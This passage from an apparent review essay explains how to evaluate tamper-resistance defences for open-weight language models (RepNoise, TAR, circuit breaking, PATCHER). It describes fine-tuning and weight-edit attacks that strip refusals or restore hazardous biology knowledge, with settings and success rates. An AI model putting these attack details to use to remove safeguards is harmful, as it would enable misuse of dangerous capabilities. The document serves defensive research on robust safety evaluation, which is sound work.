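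One of the two remaining defences trains the classifier on attacked pictures. It kept 47% accuracy under tailored attacks, and the researchers found nothing to contradict its inventors' claims. So these attacks don't defeat every defence, and there is much stronger evidence for a defence that survives them.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a test used a weak attack, such as when an attacker with less access does better than one with more, or when an attack with no limits still sometimes fails. The same signs are useful for customized models. If prompts alone produce more harmful answers than prompts and fine-tuning together, the fine-tuning was probably done badly.

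### How small changes reversed a verdict

Tamper resistance soon had the same problem. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested RepNoise and a version of TAR, two defences from 2024. RepNoise pushes a model's internal response to harmful material towards random noise. The version of TAR they tested was meant to make a model forget knowledge useful for biological weapons. They measured that knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25%.

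| What changed in the test | Defence | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the training examples, over five runs | RepNoise | The model stayed mostly safe | At two of three learning rates, the worst run was about as harmful as an undefended model |
| Random seed, over five runs | TAR | Two attacks failed and a third reached about 45% | All three attacks exceeded 60% in their best run |
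| Format of the test questions | TAR, first version | About 25% before any attack | Above 45% before any attack |

RepNoise's original test did not shuffle the training data, so repeating it always gave the same result. An attacker with their own copy of the model can shuffle the data and try again. If an attack works in 20% of runs, a single test will miss it 80% of the time.

Averaging results over many attacks can also hide a failure. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced the TAR defence, gives as its main figure an average over 28 attacks. Only two of those attacks trained a LoRA adapter, and both largely broke the defence. The paper acknowledges that TAR's resistance to this kind of training varied, but an average can obscure such failures. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% accuracy on a four-choice test and two restored it to 65%, the average would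 be 28%, close to the score expected from guessing.

Qi and colleagues also worked out why TAR had seemed to work. The first few training steps produced enormous gradients, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. When training started more gently, the damage largely disappeared and the attack succeeded consistently. As with the image classifiers, the defence had disrupted one way of attacking without removing what the attacker wanted. Training on material unrelated to weapons also restored most of the lost accuracy, so TAR had not really removed the model's knowledge of the subject.

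### Benchmarks of tampering

Later studies compared many defences under the same attacks. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested 65 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Eight methods had trained them to forget biology knowledge with dangerous uses. The researchers tried five attacks that change only the prompt and six that change the weights or internal states. These are the results for the original model and two of the defences:

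| Defence | Score on dangerous biology | Score after the best tampering attack | Conversation quality before any attack, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 1.2 |

The two defences look equally good in the first column of scores. TAR looks much better in the second, but the last column shows that it ruined the model's general ability. Every method that preserved general ability lost more than 30 percentage points of its protection after fine-tuning with at most 16 steps and 128 examples.

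Che and colleagues combined forgetting and ability in one score:

(fall in dangerous knowledge − fall in general ability) / largest possible fall in dangerous knowledge.

TAR reduced dangerous knowledge by 0.42 and general ability by 0.38. The score is the difference between these two falls, 0.04, divided by the largest possible fall, 0.45 (from 70% to guessing), which gives TAR 0.09. Circuit breaking scores 0.96, close to a perfect 1. The score describes the model before an attack, so it doesn't measure whether the protection lasts.

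In a partly blind test, staff at the UK AI Security Institute ran prompt attacks that the study's other researchers couldn't see. On 60 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as these attacks. Fine-tuning can therefore help a developer make a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might achieve, even for a model it never intends to release.

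A benchmark needs more than one kind of attack. In *TamperBench*, one kind did the most harm on 14 of the 21 models, but other kinds did more on the remaining seven. Hossain and colleagues also point out that inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers had found that the best withstood several hundred.

Developers of open models seem to have done little of this testing themselves. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025) found no public sign that they had thoroughly assessed what their models could do with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss followed a month later.

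### A defence tested against adaptive attacks

PATCHER, a defence from June 2026, shows how much such testing has improved and what it still leaves out. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a method with two alternating stages. First, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. The developer then trains the real weights θ to minimize

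α · R(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · R(θ),

where R is the loss on refusals. With α = 0.5, the model learns to refuse equally with and without the attack added to its weights. The developer reuses the same δ for 1,000 steps before simulating a new attack, and repeats the cycle 15 times. This takes 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

In the main test, the attacker fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, 200 of them harmful. The researchers then tried four kinds of adaptive attack, which changed the training settings, the loss, the order of the data, or the fine-tuning method. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over three sets of dangerous requests. For each kind of adaptive attack, it shows the version that did best against PATCHER.

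| Attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Different settings (five times the learning rate) | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| Different loss (preference tuning first) | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Different order (harmful examples last) | 44.5% | 30.8% |
| Different method (an adapter, at the higher learning rate) | 73.9% | 63.3% |

PATCHER did better than ordinary safety training in every row, but an attacker who holds the weights can choose the learning rate. They would pick the higher one and succeed about 64% of the time. In two of the four tests with a different loss, ordinary safety training did slightly better than PATCHER.

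The choice of judge affects the result nearly as much as the choice of attack. In the main test, one model judged which answers were harmful, and PATCHER's advantage was 30 percentage points. When four other models judged the same test, the advantage was between 3 and 6 points. The researchers checked their main judge against one person's labels and found reasonable agreement, but they don't report the agreement for each defence separately, so the check doesn't explain the difference.

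The source of the harmful examples matters too. PATCHER trained on examples from BeaverTails, and the main test used the same collection. When the attacker used a different collection, the attack's success rate on one set of requests was 71.4% against PATCHER and 76.1% against ordinary safety training.

The main results cover five random seeds, but the results for adaptive attacks have no margin of error. The researchers mostly changed one setting at a time, while a real attacker could combine changes. Someone who had never heard of PATCHER might also try most of these changes. Every weight attack in the paper involves training, although the attacker it describes has full access to the weights.

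### Common errors and how to spot them

| Error | How it shows in a paper | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one harmful fraction | Every attack file contains the same share of harmful examples, often 10% or 20% | Results from 0% to 100% |
| Testing only fine-tuning against someone who holds the weights | Every attack in the results has a learning rate | Direct edits to weights and internal states as well |
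| Testing only known triggers | The people who built the detector also planted the backdoors | Triggers that a separate team chose and kept secret |
| Leaving the model too damaged to use | Harm falls sharply, and the ability scores are missing or much lower | Ability before and after the attack, on several kinds of task |
| Averaging over similar attacks | The main table has one figure for dozens of attacks | The worst result for each kind of attack |
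| Testing on familiar data | One collection supplies both the training and test questions | Questions and attacks from other sources |

Many papers on fine-tuning services make the mistake of fixing the fraction of harmful data in advance, whereas PATCHER varies it. Another mistake is to test a defence on examples that were also used to train and attack it. Qi and colleagues found that 75.3% of RepNoise's test examples also appeared in its training and attack data.

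Testing a defence only against fine-tuning is an especially serious error for open models. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or internal states with far fewer resources, without changing the weights. Kuo and colleagues showed that a weight edit simpler than fine-tuning defeated defences built against fine-tuning.

### When a higher cost is worth reporting

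Some researchers object that worst-case testing is too harsh, because a defence fails if one attack gets through, even if it would have stopped most attackers or made the rest use more resources. The objection has some force, since people often rely on imperfect security. Qi and colleagues give the example of a safe with a TL-15 rating, which certifies that it can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Such a safe is useful if a guard checks it every ten minutes.

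The rating works because it names the tools and the time. A defence for a model needs the same, and the natural measure is the cheapest successful attack that testers can find:

C = the lowest cost of producing a model that is harmful enough and still able enough to be useful.

The benefit of the defence is C with the defence minus C without it. Testers have to search equally hard for attacks in both cases, or the difference will partly measure their own effort. They should also report the resources needed to find the attack separately from those needed to repeat it, since later attackers can copy a published method.

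*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that researchers more often count fine-tuning steps. Steps are a poor measure of an attack's cost because one step may process four examples or 64, and many steps can still be cheap. The 10,000 steps that O'Brien's filtered models withstood took only about 34 processor-hours, or roughly $100 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. The experiment therefore shows that breaking the defence costs more than $100 plus the cost of collecting the data, but not how much more.

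Measuring a model throughout an attack helps to show when it fails. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) tested models every 100 steps to distinguish a defence that lasts 400 steps from one that fails after 50. At each test, it multiplied a safety score by an ability score, then summed the products over the whole attack. TAR came last of 11 models because its ability was so low.

This total is less suitable for measuring the effort an attack takes, because it falls when the attack ruins the model's ability. That loss is a failure for the attacker, and SEAM, the self-destructing defence, is designed to cause it. It would be better to require that the model perform well before the attack, then record when the attacked copy first becomes both harmful and useful.

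A cost increase is worth reporting if it is large compared with what the attacker can spend and the attacker has no cheaper route, such as another open model. Raising the cost from $2 to $20 is a tenfold increase, but it would deter almost nobody. The number of attackers who have to pay also matters. Every customer who attacks a fine-tuning service pays for their own attempt, but if 1,000 people share an altered open model that cost $1,200 to make, the cost is $1.20 each.

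Honest customers can weaken a model's refusals by accident. A defence against such accidents should be judged by its average result, not its worst case. In *TamperBench*, a defence called CRL lowered the average harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but left it at 0.85 after deliberate attacks. A provider could reasonably use CRL to prevent accidents, as long as nobody advertises it as protection against attackers.

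### A properly stated claim

PATCHER's evidence would support a claim like this one, made to a fine-tuning provider:

PATCHER reduces the harm that customers can do through their choice of fine-tuning data, as long as the provider fixes the training settings. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attacker submitted 1,000 examples, 200 of them harmful, and training lasted 2,000 steps. Over five runs, the model with PATCHER complied with 21% of dangerous requests after fine-tuning, compared with 51% for the model with ordinary safety training. Four other judges put the difference at only 3 to 6 percentage points. When the harmful examples came from another source, compliance with PATCHER reached 71% on one set of requests. The model with PATCHER scored 42% on a separate general knowledge test after fine-tuning, compared with 36% for the other model. The tests did not measure refusals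 of harmless requests or the price of a successful attack, and the attacker did not design the file around the defence. The claim of reduced harm does not cover customers who can choose the learning rate, because a rate five times higher raised compliance to 64%. It also does not cover anyone who holds the weights.
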